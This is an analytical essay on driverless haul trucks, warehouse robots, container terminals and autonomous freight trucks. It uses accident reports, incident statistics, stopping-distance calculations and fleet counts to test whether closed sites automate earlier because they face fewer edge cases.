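- In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped after losing its wireless connection. When the connection returned, the truck detected a parked truck behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into it anyway. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous system had failed, according to *Not so autonomous*, a news report on the collision. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some kind of communication error.
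- At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, a stationary truck moved while an electrician was working on it and crushed a parked service vehicle, as AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle* reports. The autonomous system is not thought to have caused the movement.

In the most recent serious accident, on 12 November 2026, a driverless Caterpillar truck left the road and fell down a drop at the Centinela copper mine in Chile. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that the truck had lost its connection to the control system shortly before. Chile's mining regulator confirmed the accident and said nobody was hurt, but investigators haven't established whether the lost connection caused it.

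Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* suggests that a remote operator lost the ability to steer and brake, but these trucks normally steer themselves and should stop when they lose contact. The newspaper's more useful point is that a truck needs room to stop and may lose its signal on a slope or near an edge. By the estimates above, a truck travelling at 40 km/h down a dry 10% slope needs 42 metres to stop.

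### 998 incidents at one mine

Accident reports show how the layers can fail, but not how often. Pascoe and his supervisors counted incidents at one mine, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as Jimblebar, while the mine switched from human drivers to driverless trucks. They read 1,223 reports from the financial years 2014 to 2018, found 998 that involved haul trucks, and sorted those by who was driving, what happened and which hazard caused it.

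Pascoe widened the search beyond health and safety reports because staff had filed some of the driverless trucks' incidents as financial losses.

| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million truck-hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 136 | 3 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 33 |
| Failures to give way | 74 | 0 |
| Slides (with drivers) or lane breaches (driverless) | 20 | 190 |

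The incident rates imply about 585,000 hours with drivers and 499,000 without. The driverless rate is about 10% lower, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The kinds of incident changed much more. Removing the driver almost eliminated injuries, many of which had been to backs, shoulders and necks. Contact with other machines fell by about 71% per hour.

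The rise in lane breaches is harder to interpret, because a control system can detect every breach, while a human driver who drifts across a lane without touching anything may not report it. Some of the rise may therefore come from better records.

Pascoe also reports that the mine's overall incident rate fell by 91%, from 589 per million truck-hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this fall as evidence of safer haulage, but the reported rates are inconsistent. The rate for the whole period is 921, which is higher than the rate in any single year. That is impossible, because the whole-period rate is an average of the yearly rates.

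The 2018 figure of 51 incidents per million hours also looks too low. Driverless incidents averaged 86 a year and were rising. At that rate, even 86 incidents in 2018 would require 1.7 million truck-hours, more than the total for all five years. Jimblebar may well have become much safer, but the 91% figure isn't reliable evidence of it.

### Where the remaining edge cases are

The accidents suggest that the edge cases left in a mine occur mostly where people, plans and machines meet, and where the site changes. Pascoe's data allow a rough check. He sorted the 432 driverless incidents into 31 types of hazard, which fall into five broader groups:

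| Where the problem arose | Examples | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other machines near the truck | Bulldozers clearing rock, excavators, graders, pickups | 175 | 41% |
| The road | Wet surfaces, rocks, earth banks | 163 | 38% |
| Radio and other technology | Lost connections, faulty position icons | 48 | 11% |
| Plans and instructions | Unsurveyed piles of rock, unlocked areas, wrong tipping points | 34 | 8% |
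| Everything else | Mechanical faults, refuelling | 12 | 3% |

Other machines and faulty plans account for the 48% of incidents that happened where people, plans and machines meet. A few of the machines may have been other driverless trucks, which would lower the figure slightly. Adding the road brings the total to 86%, but that total relies heavily on the phrase "where the site changes", which is broad enough to include almost any weather. Wet roads caused 116 incidents, more than any other hazard. The March 2019 collision was therefore an example of the most common problem in the mine's own records.

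Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found a similar pattern across the state in 53 summaries of driverless truck incidents, which the regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a staffed vehicle entered a truck's reserved lane, and seven of these ended in a collision. Another 10 incidents were slides on wet roads. The regulator chose these incidents to warn the industry, so the proportions may not match those for all incidents.

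Several of the 18 involved the screens that were meant to prevent them. One driver was zooming out to find a truck's reserved lane when the truck's headlights turned towards him. Another was looking at a screen between the front seats instead of at the road. The trackers had removed one edge case, the hidden vehicle, but drivers could now misread the display or look at it at the wrong moment.

Pascoe's counts also give a rough idea of how long the mine's tail is. A standard estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. Eight of the 31 kinds of hazard appeared once in 432 events, so the estimate is about 2%. In the imaginary world with 100,000 kinds of event, the same calculation after 1,000 events would give about 99%. This suggests that the mine has a short tail, but Pascoe chose the categories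 after reading the reports, and finer ones would raise the estimate. To compare the mine with a city, somebody would need to sort a robotaxi fleet's failures in the same way.

The department published the code's list of possible risks in 2015, before most of these accidents. The list includes skidding, lost communications, approaching a machine that has failed, and leaving the programmed path and falling to another level. The slides, the boarding incident and the accident at Centinela all match items on it. The entries "other human errors" and "natural phenomena" are so broad that almost any accident would match one of them, but the specific entries show that the industry already knew about the main hazards. The accidents happened because the controls depended on somebody marking a junction, slowing the trucks or checking a light.

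Known hazards can also combine. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way at a junction and passed less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck, which braked and stopped. The driver didn't report it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and they warn that the same behaviour could kill someone if the truck lost traction. A truck at 20 km/h would need about 16 metres to stop on a wet, level road. The code advises mines to consider a separate road for light vehicles, which would remove that danger without relying on the driver's judgement or the truck's brakes.

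## Warehouses, ports and fixed freight routes

Many more driverless machines carry goods inside warehouses than work in mines, and others move containers through ports or haul freight along a few chosen roads. Operators control the surroundings to very different degrees in these settings, and the machine has to handle whatever the operator doesn't control.

| Setting | Who else is there | What the operator controls |
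|---|---|---|
| Closed warehouse floor | Nobody, in normal running | The floor, the shelves and every route |
| Shared warehouse aisle | Staff on foot, forklift drivers | The floor, the speed limits and who may enter |
| Container terminal or truck yard | Staff in marked areas, visiting lorries | The ground, the gates and most of the traffic |
| Private industrial road | Other industrial traffic | The road and, up to a point, who uses it |
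| Chosen freeway | Anyone with a vehicle | Which roads to use, and when |

### A floor closed to people

Kiva Systems, an American company founded in 2003, designed warehouse robots that drive under free-standing shelving units, lift them and carry them to the edge of the floor, where people pick out the items for each order. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and announced in July 2025 that it had deployed one million robots, including several later designs.

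The floor has a grid of stickers, each with a square barcode. A robot tracks its position by counting its wheel turns between stickers and photographing each sticker it passes over. If the wheel count is wrong by 1%, the robot drifts by a centimetre over one metre, and the next sticker corrects it. Without stickers, it could be a metre out after 100 metres, far enough to hit a shelf.

Central software decides which robot fetches which shelf and stops two robots from claiming the same square of floor, much as a mine's control system reserves stretches of lane. The robots don't have to predict what strangers will do, because there are none on the floor. Unexpected things still happen, such as a bottle falling off a shelf and blocking a square. When Amazon's staff go in to clear it, they wear vests that signal the robots to slow down or stop.

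The robots of Ocado, a British online grocer, run on rails above a deep stack of crates. They reach 4 metres per second and pass one another with about 5 millimetres to spare. At that speed, a robot that is a tenth of a second late is 40 centimetres behind its planned position.

In July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Ocado evacuated the building, and about 100 firefighters attended. The company said the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but it had to cancel thousands of orders. An earlier fire, in February 2019, started with an electrical fault in a charging unit and destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover.

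Keeping people off the grid protected them from the collision but didn't limit the damage to the business. Battery-powered robots ran above tightly packed goods, so a small fault could stop the whole building. Such a fire, like a failure that affects a whole robotaxi fleet, is rare enough that a warehouse could run for years before the weakness showed up.

### The people beside the robots

Robotic warehouses can hurt people in ways other than collisions. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, using injury records that employers file with the American workplace-safety regulator. Severe injuries, broadly those that keep somebody off work, were about 40% lower at the robotic warehouses, while less severe injuries were about 77% higher.

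The total number of injuries rises if minor ones make up more than about a third of the starting number. A warehouse that started with 100 severe and 100 minor injuries would end up with 60 severe and 177 minor ones, about 19% more in total.

A change in the work probably explains both results. Robots take over the long walks and some of the heavy handling, but managers can expect a faster pace from pickers who stand in one place and repeat the same reach and twist for a whole shift. Burtch and colleagues found that minor injuries rose most in peak periods such as Amazon's Prime Day, which fits that explanation.

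However, Amazon chose which warehouses would get robots, so warehouses with and without them may also differ in age, size or the goods they handle. The records also come from a single employer. This makes the percentages less certain, but the increase in minor injuries is large enough to take seriously. Injuries almost disappeared at the Jimblebar mine because the trucks no longer carried drivers, whereas warehouses still have workers, and the robots help set their pace.

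### Sharing an aisle

Many warehouses can't close their floors, because staff and forklifts need the same aisles as the robots. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers this case. So does ANSI R15.08, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, including those that choose their own way round an obstacle and those that carry a robotic arm.

Under ISO 3691-4, a driverless truck that works where people walk must detect them and stop before it hits them. When it has to switch that detection off, for instance to drive right up to a rack and collect a pallet, it may go no faster than 0.3 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace.

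Warehouse robots usually detect obstacles with a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a flat plane roughly 20 centimetres above the floor. Engineers define an area ahead of the robot called the protective field. If the scanner detects anything inside it, a safety controller applies the brakes, whatever the navigation software is doing. Many robots also have a larger warning field, where they slow down first. The scanner doesn't have to identify an object to trigger a stop, so a worker in an unfamiliar yellow raincoat stops the robot just as a cardboard box would.

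The field has to be long enough for the robot to stop before it reaches a person who is walking towards it. If the robot's speed is *v*, its response time *t*, its braking rate *a* and the person's walking speed *w*, the length is:

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *c*

The terms *vt* + *v*²/2*a* give the robot's stopping distance, as they do for a mine truck. The robot takes *t* + *v*/*a* seconds to stop, so *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*) is how far the person walks in that time. The last term, *c*, allows for measurement error.

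Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It stops in 1.8 seconds and travels about 1.6 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed safety engineers normally assume, covers 2.9 metres in that time. Allowing 10 centimetres for error, the robot must start braking when they are 4.6 metres apart.

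| Robot's speed (m/s) | Robot travels before stopping | Person walks meanwhile | Field length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 metres | 1.0 metres | 1.2 metres |
| 1.0 | 0.8 metres | 2.1 metres | 3.0 metres |
| 1.5 | 1.6 metres | 2.9 metres | 4.6 metres |
| 2.0 | 2.6 metres | 3.7 metres | 6.4 metres |

The person covers more of the gap than the robot at every speed in the table. A robot with a field long enough to allow for a walking person would keep stopping in a busy aisle, so designers often size the field for somebody standing still and rely on a walking person to stop too. This shortens the field to about 1.7 metres at 1.5 metres per second. That is reasonable for an alert adult, but less so for somebody walking backwards while pulling a trolley.

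If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead of a robot and stands still, the robot can stop in time only if it is going slower than about 1.1 metres per second, so sites lower the speed limit near the ends of aisles. On a slippery floor that halves the braking rate, the stopping distance at 1.5 metres per second increases from 1.6 metres to 2.7. The robot's flat laser beam can also pass beneath a forklift's raised forks or miss somebody leaning into the aisle, unless engineers add cameras or more scanners.

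Slowing down or stopping handles all these cases with little delay or risk. A robot that stops in a warehouse aisle holds up work for a few seconds, and no vehicle will hit it at 65 mph.

### Container terminals and truck yards

Container terminals apply the closed-floor design outdoors at a much larger scale. In 1993, a terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles to carry containers between the quay cranes and the storage stacks. The vehicles find their position from transponders buried in the paving, which do the same job as Kiva's stickers. Central software assigns their routes.

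People still work inside automated terminals. Some fix or release the locks that hold containers together, others look after refrigerated containers, and lorry drivers arrive all day to collect or deliver boxes. The terminals mostly keep these people apart from the driverless vehicles. Visiting lorries stop at the landward end of the stacks, and the driverless vehicles stay at the other end. Lorries differ in height and drivers don't all park straight. Some terminals handle this small edge case by having a person in a control room take over the crane for the last few metres above every visiting lorry.

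A truck yard at a distribution centre is less orderly. Trailers belong to different companies and stand wherever the last driver left them, people walk between them, and somebody has to connect the brake hoses. Freight journeys also start and end in yards, so a truck that drives itself only on the freeway needs human drivers at both ends.

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, is trying to remove that hand-over. Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes preparations for its trucks to drive inside three customers' yards, and supervised tests at weigh stations and truck-stop fuel pumps. Aurora expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' own sites. Driving a few hundred metres in a yard can require more kinds of manoeuvre than the whole freeway leg, which may be hundreds of miles long.

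### Private roads in the Permian Basin

Kodiak, another American developer, put its first driverless trucks on private roads. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions supplies sand to oil companies in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in Texas and New Mexico. Drilling crews there pump the sand into wells to keep the cracked rock open. Atlas owns and operates the trucks, according to Kodiak's *best of 2025*. Atlas had two driverless trucks at the start of 2025 and 10 by the end of September.

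Kodiak had delivered 37 trucks by the end of September 2026, according to NewsBreak's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Its paid driverless hours had passed 58,000, up from the 10,700 that Kodiak (2026) reported in March. The increase of about 47,000 hours over roughly 200 days means that, on average, about ten trucks were operating at any moment.

These roads are harder for self-driving trucks than mine roads but easier than freeways. They are rough and dusty, and other industrial traffic uses them, but the trucks drive more slowly than they would on a freeway and repeat a small set of routes. A truck that stops in a dust cloud delays a sand delivery, but it isn't in the path of commuter traffic.

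By November 2026, almost two years after Atlas received its first driverless trucks, Kodiak had not yet run a truck on a public freeway without a person in the cab. It planned to do so by the end of the year, with five trucks carrying IKEA's freight on 219 miles of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Kodiak had already driven more than 800,000 autonomous miles with IKEA's freight over four years.

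Kodiak's chief executive, Donald Burnette, told investors that the company's "autonomy readiness measure" had risen from 91% to 99% in one quarter. The measure tracks progress towards the launch, not the probability that a truck will handle the situations it meets. The remaining work included assessing the risks specific to highways, checking the main and backup control systems and finishing the simulations. Kodiak's new in-house simulator can run more than 2 million tests an hour, though this mostly helps with dangers the company's engineers already know about.

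Backup controls matter much more on a freeway than in a warehouse. If a warehouse robot's computer fails, the safe response is to brake and cut power to the wheels. A truck in the middle lane at 65 mph must keep steering until it is out of traffic. If that takes ten seconds, the backup controls have to work for 290 metres after the main system fails.

### One freeway at a time

Freeway driving involves few kinds of manoeuvre. The truck keeps to its lane, adjusts its speed, changes lanes, merges and exits. There is normally no oncoming traffic to turn across and no crosswalk. A truck that repeats the same route can also have a detailed, recent map of all of it. But the road is still open to everyone, so freight is a less narrow application than it looks.

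Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, and it widened its operational design domain (ODD) in steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Driving at night |
| By October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, after checks on how the trucks respond to dust storms |
| December 2025 | Ten driverless trucks |
| March 2026 | Dallas to Laredo and back |
| July 2026 | New trucks, designed to run without an observer in the cab |

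Trucking Dive reported in 2025 that Aurora had launched its route from Fort Worth to El Paso while still validating the return journey. Each direction has its own ramps, signs and roadworks, so knowledge of one doesn't fully transfer to the other.

Aurora validated later routes faster. It validated driverless trips in both directions between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of starting supervised runs there. This suggests that a new stretch of freeway in the same region adds few new kinds of situation, at least few that turn up in six weeks. The climate also helps, because Aurora is expanding across the Sun Belt, the southern United States, where snow and ice are rare.

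Paccar, the manufacturer of Aurora's trucks, asked for an observer to ride in them because it was concerned about prototype parts, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora still calls these trips driverless because the observer wasn't there to drive. In July 2026, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks based on a different manufacturer's vehicle, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

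### Seeing far enough to stop

A loaded truck needs much more room to stop than a car. Suppose a self-driving truck responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a dry road. From 65 mph it stops in about 120 metres, while a car that responds as fast but brakes at 6 stops in about 85. If a wet road reduces the truck's braking to 2.5, it needs about 180 metres.

Aurora's answer is to detect objects further ahead. Aurora (2026), in slides for a California state commission, describes a lidar that measures an object's distance and speed at the same time. An ordinary lidar times pulses of light, and software has to compare several readings to work out how fast something is moving. Aurora's lidar sends a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily, and an object's movement shifts the frequency of the reflection. The truck can therefore tell sooner whether another truck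 is stationary or moving slowly.

The newest version has a range of one kilometre, which a truck at 65 mph covers in about 34 seconds. A driver who looks up from a phone has far less time to react, but a truck that asks for remote assistance at one kilometre could wait 30 seconds for the answer and still have just enough room to brake on a dry road.

The truck can see the full kilometre only on a straight, fairly flat road with nothing tall in the way. A bend, the crest of a hill or another truck 50 metres ahead can hide a stopped car. Small or dark objects, such as a strip of tyre, reflect less light, so the truck detects them later. Even if it detects cones a kilometre away, it may not recognise that they close the lane, as Waymo's robotaxis have failed to do.

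### Dust, rain and closed lanes

Dust storms in west Texas and Arizona can cut visibility within minutes, so Aurora had to validate its trucks' response to them before it opened its route to El Paso. According to Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the system slows the truck when it meets a dust storm. If the sensors can see only 50 metres, the truck in the example above must be travelling below about 40 mph to stop within that distance. At 25 metres, the limit is about 27 mph.

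Drivers behind the truck may not slow down when it does, so it also has to leave the road before one of them hits it. The safety plan therefore has to include suitable exits or wide shoulders, and a company that runs only a few routes can at least locate them in advance.

Rain and roadworks took Aurora longer to handle. In February 2026, Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) described the system as general enough to begin expanding across the Sun Belt. Three months later, more than a year after its first driverless trip, Aurora was still preparing a software release for more severe rain and "the full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" on its freeway routes. It had chosen those routes itself, but had not yet validated the system for some of their work zones.

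A fixed route makes planned closures easier to handle. Staff can check a short list of roads each evening and delay a truck or put a driver in it if a crew is about to close lanes. They can't do this for a closure that begins after the truck has left, so Aurora is adding the ability to change routes during a trip.

A diversion is harder for a truck than for a car because the truck may meet low bridges, tight corners and town streets with pedestrians. The driving system must then handle a wider range of conditions at short notice. Aurora's trucks get some practice with town driving on the way to and from the freeway in Houston, but they cover the same seven miles of ordinary streets each time.

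### When the truck has to stop

A truck that pulls over is still a hazard. American trucks are about 2.6 metres wide and a full freeway shoulder is about 3 metres, which leaves less than half a metre between the truck and the traffic. Federal rules therefore require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles or similar devices, with the furthest about 60 metres back on a divided highway. At 65 mph, that gives an approaching driver about two more seconds of warning.

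A truck with nobody on board can't set out warning triangles. US authorities have given Aurora a five-year exemption that lets its trucks use warning lights on the cab instead, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors. The lights come on at once, whereas a driver needs several minutes to set out triangles and has to walk along the edge of the freeway. But unlike triangles, the lights need electrical power, and a power failure may be the reason the truck stopped. The safety argument for the exemption therefore depends partly on a reliable separate power supply.

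### A short record and a small fleet

Aurora had driven more than 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026 without a collision that it attributed to its system. By the mileage formula, this is very little evidence of safety. At the RAND report's rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles for all American vehicles, human drivers would average 0.7 crashes over that distance and have none about half the time. Aurora's count also excludes collisions it blames on others, which makes a count of zero even more likely.

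A large fleet of trucks can build up miles quickly. According to Aurora, its busiest trucks drive at a rate of more than 225,000 miles a year, so 200 trucks at that rate would drive 45 million miles a year. Based on RAND's figure, they would need about six years without a death to show that their death rate is below the human average. That figure covers every kind of road and vehicle, so it is only a rough guide for freeway freight.

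The fleet is far smaller than that. In the summer of 2026, Aurora's chief executive said in Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* that the company had 25 trucks operating and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. In early December, *Aurora Innovation Aktie* still put the number built or in the fleet at just over 20, with 20 more due each week. Even at that pace, Aurora would enter 2027 with about 100 trucks.

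finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) attributes this delay to late hardware and to quality checks on components at the factories that assemble the trucks, so edge cases don't seem to have caused it.

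## Do narrow applications really progress faster, and is it because of edge cases?

Late hardware seems to have held back Aurora's fleet in 2026 more than edge cases did, so a slow rollout doesn't prove that a road is hard to drive on. Nor does an early start prove that a site is easy. The argument that mines automated first because they have fewer edge cases has several steps:

1. Most of the remaining risk on open roads lies in rare situations.
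2. Developers can't show before release that their vehicles handle those situations.
3. The operator of a closed site can remove most of them.
4. Stopping the vehicle deals safely with the rest.
5. Closed sites therefore get driverless vehicles earlier.

Closed sites could also have come first for other reasons, such as the money that mining companies stood to save.

### Who started first and who grew faster

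The first mines adopted driverless equipment in 2008, but uptake was slow for years afterward (Robarts, 2025, *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*). Caterpillar started five years after Komatsu (Caterpillar, 2022, *Milestone*). In 2026, Komatsu's 1,000th driverless truck went to a gold mine in Nevada (*Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*).

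GlobalData, a research company that tracks trucks mine by mine, has the widest count in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). Mining Technology published GlobalData's figures for 2024 and 2025. The table's figures for robotaxis in China come from Pony AI's quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and an earlier count in a Vietnamese news report, Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*.

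| Fleet | Earlier count | Latest count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu mine trucks (from 2008) | Over 100, end of 2017 | 1,000, April 2026 | About tenfold in eight years |
| Caterpillar mine trucks (from 2013) | About 390, 2020 | Over 550, September 2022 | 40% in two years |
| All mine trucks in China | 562, July 2024 | 3,843, July 2026 | Nearly sevenfold in two years |
| All mine trucks elsewhere | 1,518, July 2024 | 1,841, July 2026 | 21% in two years |
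| Waymo robotaxis (from 2020) | About 3,000, February 2026 | 4,488, November 2026 | 50% in nine months |
| Pony AI robotaxis | 1,446, March 2026 | 2,768, September 2026 | 91% in six months |

China accounted for about 91% of the driverless mine trucks added in those two years. Its count reached 2,090 in July 2025. That year, Mining Technology reported a forecast of close to 5,000 trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, which was out of date within 12 months.

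The truck counts are rough. GlobalData's 2026 total of 5,684 includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still carry a driver. Robarts refers to the number "identified" in China, so some of the growth may come from better counting. Two Chinese suppliers also report more trucks combined than GlobalData finds in all of China. EACON has delivered more than 3,000, according to Skillings, a mining publication, and CiDi has shipped more than 1,900 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Some of those trucks are abroad, and others may not be in service yet.

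Robotaxis now outnumber autonomous mine trucks. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports that the Chinese company had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, which brings the total for Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide to about 9,500. Baidu's Apollo Go had deployed at least another 1,000 by January, according to Mint's *Why China is pulling ahead in the robotaxi race*. Some of these cars may still have a safety operator on board. Even in 2025, there were roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*, compared with 3,832 autonomous mine trucks that July.

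Mines are ahead on a different measure, the share of the work that driverless vehicles do. *Surface Mining Equipment Industry Report 2025* (2026) estimates that there are about 240,000 main surface-mining machines worldwide, 62% of them trucks. GlobalData's count of 5,684 would be about 4% of those trucks. Some operators are far above the average. About 90% of the haul trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia drive themselves, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026).

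Mines started about 12 years before Waymo's driverless service and have gone further at a few sites, but robotaxi fleets have grown faster. Komatsu took 18 years to reach 1,000 trucks, while Waymo passed 4,000 cars in about six years.

### Testing the steps

Nobody has measured how much of the remaining risk on open roads lies in rare situations. Lew's remark in *Chinese robotaxis race Waymo to bring driverless cars to global stage* that operators must work through "countless edge cases" is not data. Crash records give mixed evidence. Many automated vehicles crash in ordinary-looking conditions, and in most of Waymo's recent injury crashes another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which is poor evidence of what the software can't handle. Waymo's recalls over closed lanes and floods better support the claim that rare situations account for much of the remaining risk. The edge-case argument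 needs only a weaker claim, that unfamiliar situations carry enough risk to delay a release.

The claim that developers can't prove safety before release is well supported when safety is measured by deaths, but it applies to mines too. The Construction Index reports that 78 trucks converted to driverless operation at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia have covered 12.1 million kilometres. Even if nobody had died, the mileage formula would show only that the death rate was below one per 4 million kilometres. That upper limit is about 37 times the American road death rate, and the trucks covered the distance after they went into service.

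Mines put driverless vehicles to work without statistical proof of safety because they could make a simpler argument: a truck can't hit anyone if no one is in the area where it drives. A robotaxi company can't make that argument, so it has to argue that its software will recognise people and respond correctly.

Failures to give way disappeared at the Jimblebar mine when driverless trucks took over, which is reasonably good evidence that a closed site removes most edge cases involving other road users. The evidence is weaker for weather, because wet roads were the most common hazard at the mine. The total incident rate fell only slightly, so the switch to driverless trucks changed the kinds of incident more than their number.

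Stopping usually deals with the remaining edge cases, except when the road is slippery or people approach a truck that can still move. It also takes little time. If a mine truck stops ten times a day for something it can't identify, and each stop lasts five minutes, it loses 50 minutes of a 20-hour working day, or about 4%. Robarts reports that miners typically cite productivity gains of 10% to 30%, so the truck is still worth having.

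If every Waymo did the same, the fleet would make about 45,000 such stops a day among other traffic. Far fewer stops delayed emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut.

### Money and scale

A truck that works around the clock needs about four drivers, because a week has 168 hours and each driver works about 42. Automating one truck can save four wages, often at a remote site where the company also has to house its staff. A mine must pay for the radio network, maps and control room before it saves anything, so whether automation pays off depends heavily on the number of trucks.

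Caterpillar described this effect in 2022, saying that the early adopters were large mines with more than 70 trucks and that automation was becoming viable at mines with fewer than 15. If, for example, each driverless truck saves $500,000 a year and the owner wants its money back in three years, a mine with 70 trucks can spend up to $105 million on the system, but one with 15 can spend only $22.5 million.

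Small mines automated later than large ones, even though a small pit doesn't obviously contain more kinds of event. If edge cases alone decided the order, both should have automated at about the same time.

A closed site was not enough to bring early automation to the gold mines around Kalgoorlie, in Western Australia. Their first driverless haulage in normal production began in July 2026, with six trucks on the day shift at one pit, according to EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). Caterpillar's first fleets had started work 13 years earlier at iron ore mines in the same state, under the same rules. EACON converted trucks the mine already had, which kept the capital cost down. Smaller gold pits may also have tighter roads that change more often, so edge cases could explain part of the delay.

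Robarts blames the slow uptake after 2008 on capital costs, poor connectivity, old equipment that was hard to integrate, and uncertain returns. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, lists cost, regulation and skills shortages. Neither mentions rare situations, as one would expect if closing a site had dealt with most of them and left money as the main obstacle.

At a single site, Roy Hill, driverless trucks took more than three years to move their first 100 million tonnes and five months to move the most recent 100 million. Monthly tonnage rose at least sevenfold, from less than 2.8 million to 20 million. A smaller early fleet could explain this increase, even if engineers didn't spend those years fixing edge cases. If each truck had always worked at today's rate, an average of 11 trucks over the first three years would produce the same figures.

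The only cause The Construction Index gives is that the system expanded alongside the mine's own production. Roy Hill's figures would support the edge-case explanation only if the company also published how many trucks were running each month and why they stopped. The figures show that a closed site with repetitive routes doesn't guarantee a quick rollout.

### The sudden growth in China

The sevenfold growth in automation at China's coal mines between 2024 and 2026 must have had some cause other than the mines becoming simpler. Labour savings are one possibility. Hindustan Times' *Chinese businesses of all stripes are turning to Huawei* reports that the Yimin coal mine in the north-east has about 100 driverless lorries and that its operator moved 120 workers to jobs outside the pit. That is about one worker per lorry, while round-the-clock driving would need four, so wage savings may not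 be the main gain. The lorries also run through the night and in poor weather, so the mine gets more work out of each one.

Cheaper equipment is a more likely cause because it would affect both driverless mine trucks and robotaxis, which have both grown quickly in China. City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* reports that the materials for Apollo Go's sixth-generation car cost about $30,000, after lidar costs fell by more than 70%. According to Mint, a Chinese robotaxi costs about $40,000 on average, compared with $130,000 to $200,000 for one of Waymo's. If lidar for mine trucks became cheaper too, many mines that had been too small to break even on automation would have become large enough at the same time.

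State support could also have helped both. Beijing treats automated driving as a strategic industry, and several of the largest mine fleets belong to state-owned coal and power companies. Edge cases still matter, since a mine has to control them before it can use cheap trucks, but this evidence suggests they were no longer the limit on the number of trucks.

### Owners, regulators and the public

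A mining company owns both the roads and the trucks, so it pays for the radio network and keeps the savings. On public roads, different organisations bear the costs and get the benefits. Some Chinese cities are trying to solve this problem. Wuxi has connected the traffic lights at 1,723 crossroads to networks that can help robotaxis, Mint reports. Single ownership is part of the edge-case explanation rather than an alternative to it, because it allows a mine to close its roads and put trackers on every vehicle.

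The effect of regulation is easier to separate from that of edge cases. A mine deals mainly with one workplace-safety regulator, while a robotaxi company may need permission city by city. According to Báo Mới, an official at Guangzhou's test zone told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that approval of a car model covers one area and a set number of vehicles. Some cities open a large area but issue so few number plates that passengers would face long waits.

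Lew reports that Chinese regulators also froze new robotaxi approvals for several months in late 2024, after an outcry about taxi drivers' jobs. Between July 2024 and July 2025, China's mines added about 1,500 driverless trucks. The freeze probably explains some of the difference in growth between robotaxis and mining trucks in that period.

Public opinion also matters more on city streets. In March 2026, about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Semafor's *Safety fears could slow China’s robotaxi rollout* (2026) reports that Chinese consumers became warier afterwards. Three government bodies then demanded closer supervision, but existing fleets kept running, and Pony AI's grew from 1,446 to 1,975 cars in the three months after the outage.

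Permits and public opinion therefore do more to explain where robotaxis run and how many there are than to explain the gap before 2020. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2016 its cars were still test vehicles, not finished robotaxis waiting for a permit. Regulation also can't explain why Rio Tinto's mines in Western Australia automated so much earlier than Kalgoorlie's, because the same state regulator covers both.

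### Freeways and the cost of a wrong guess

Waymo began driverless service on city streets in 2020 but didn't open freeway trips to the public until November 2025. The company, the cars and many of the regulators and passengers were the same, so these factors explain little of the delay. Freeways also look simpler because they involve fewer kinds of manoeuvre. If the variety of events decided the order, freeways should have come first.

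Freeways are harder because a mistake there can be far more serious. Even a cautious stop in a live lane may cause a crash. Kodiak's trucks, for example, began working without drivers on private industrial roads, where stopping does little harm, almost two years before the company was ready to try a freeway.

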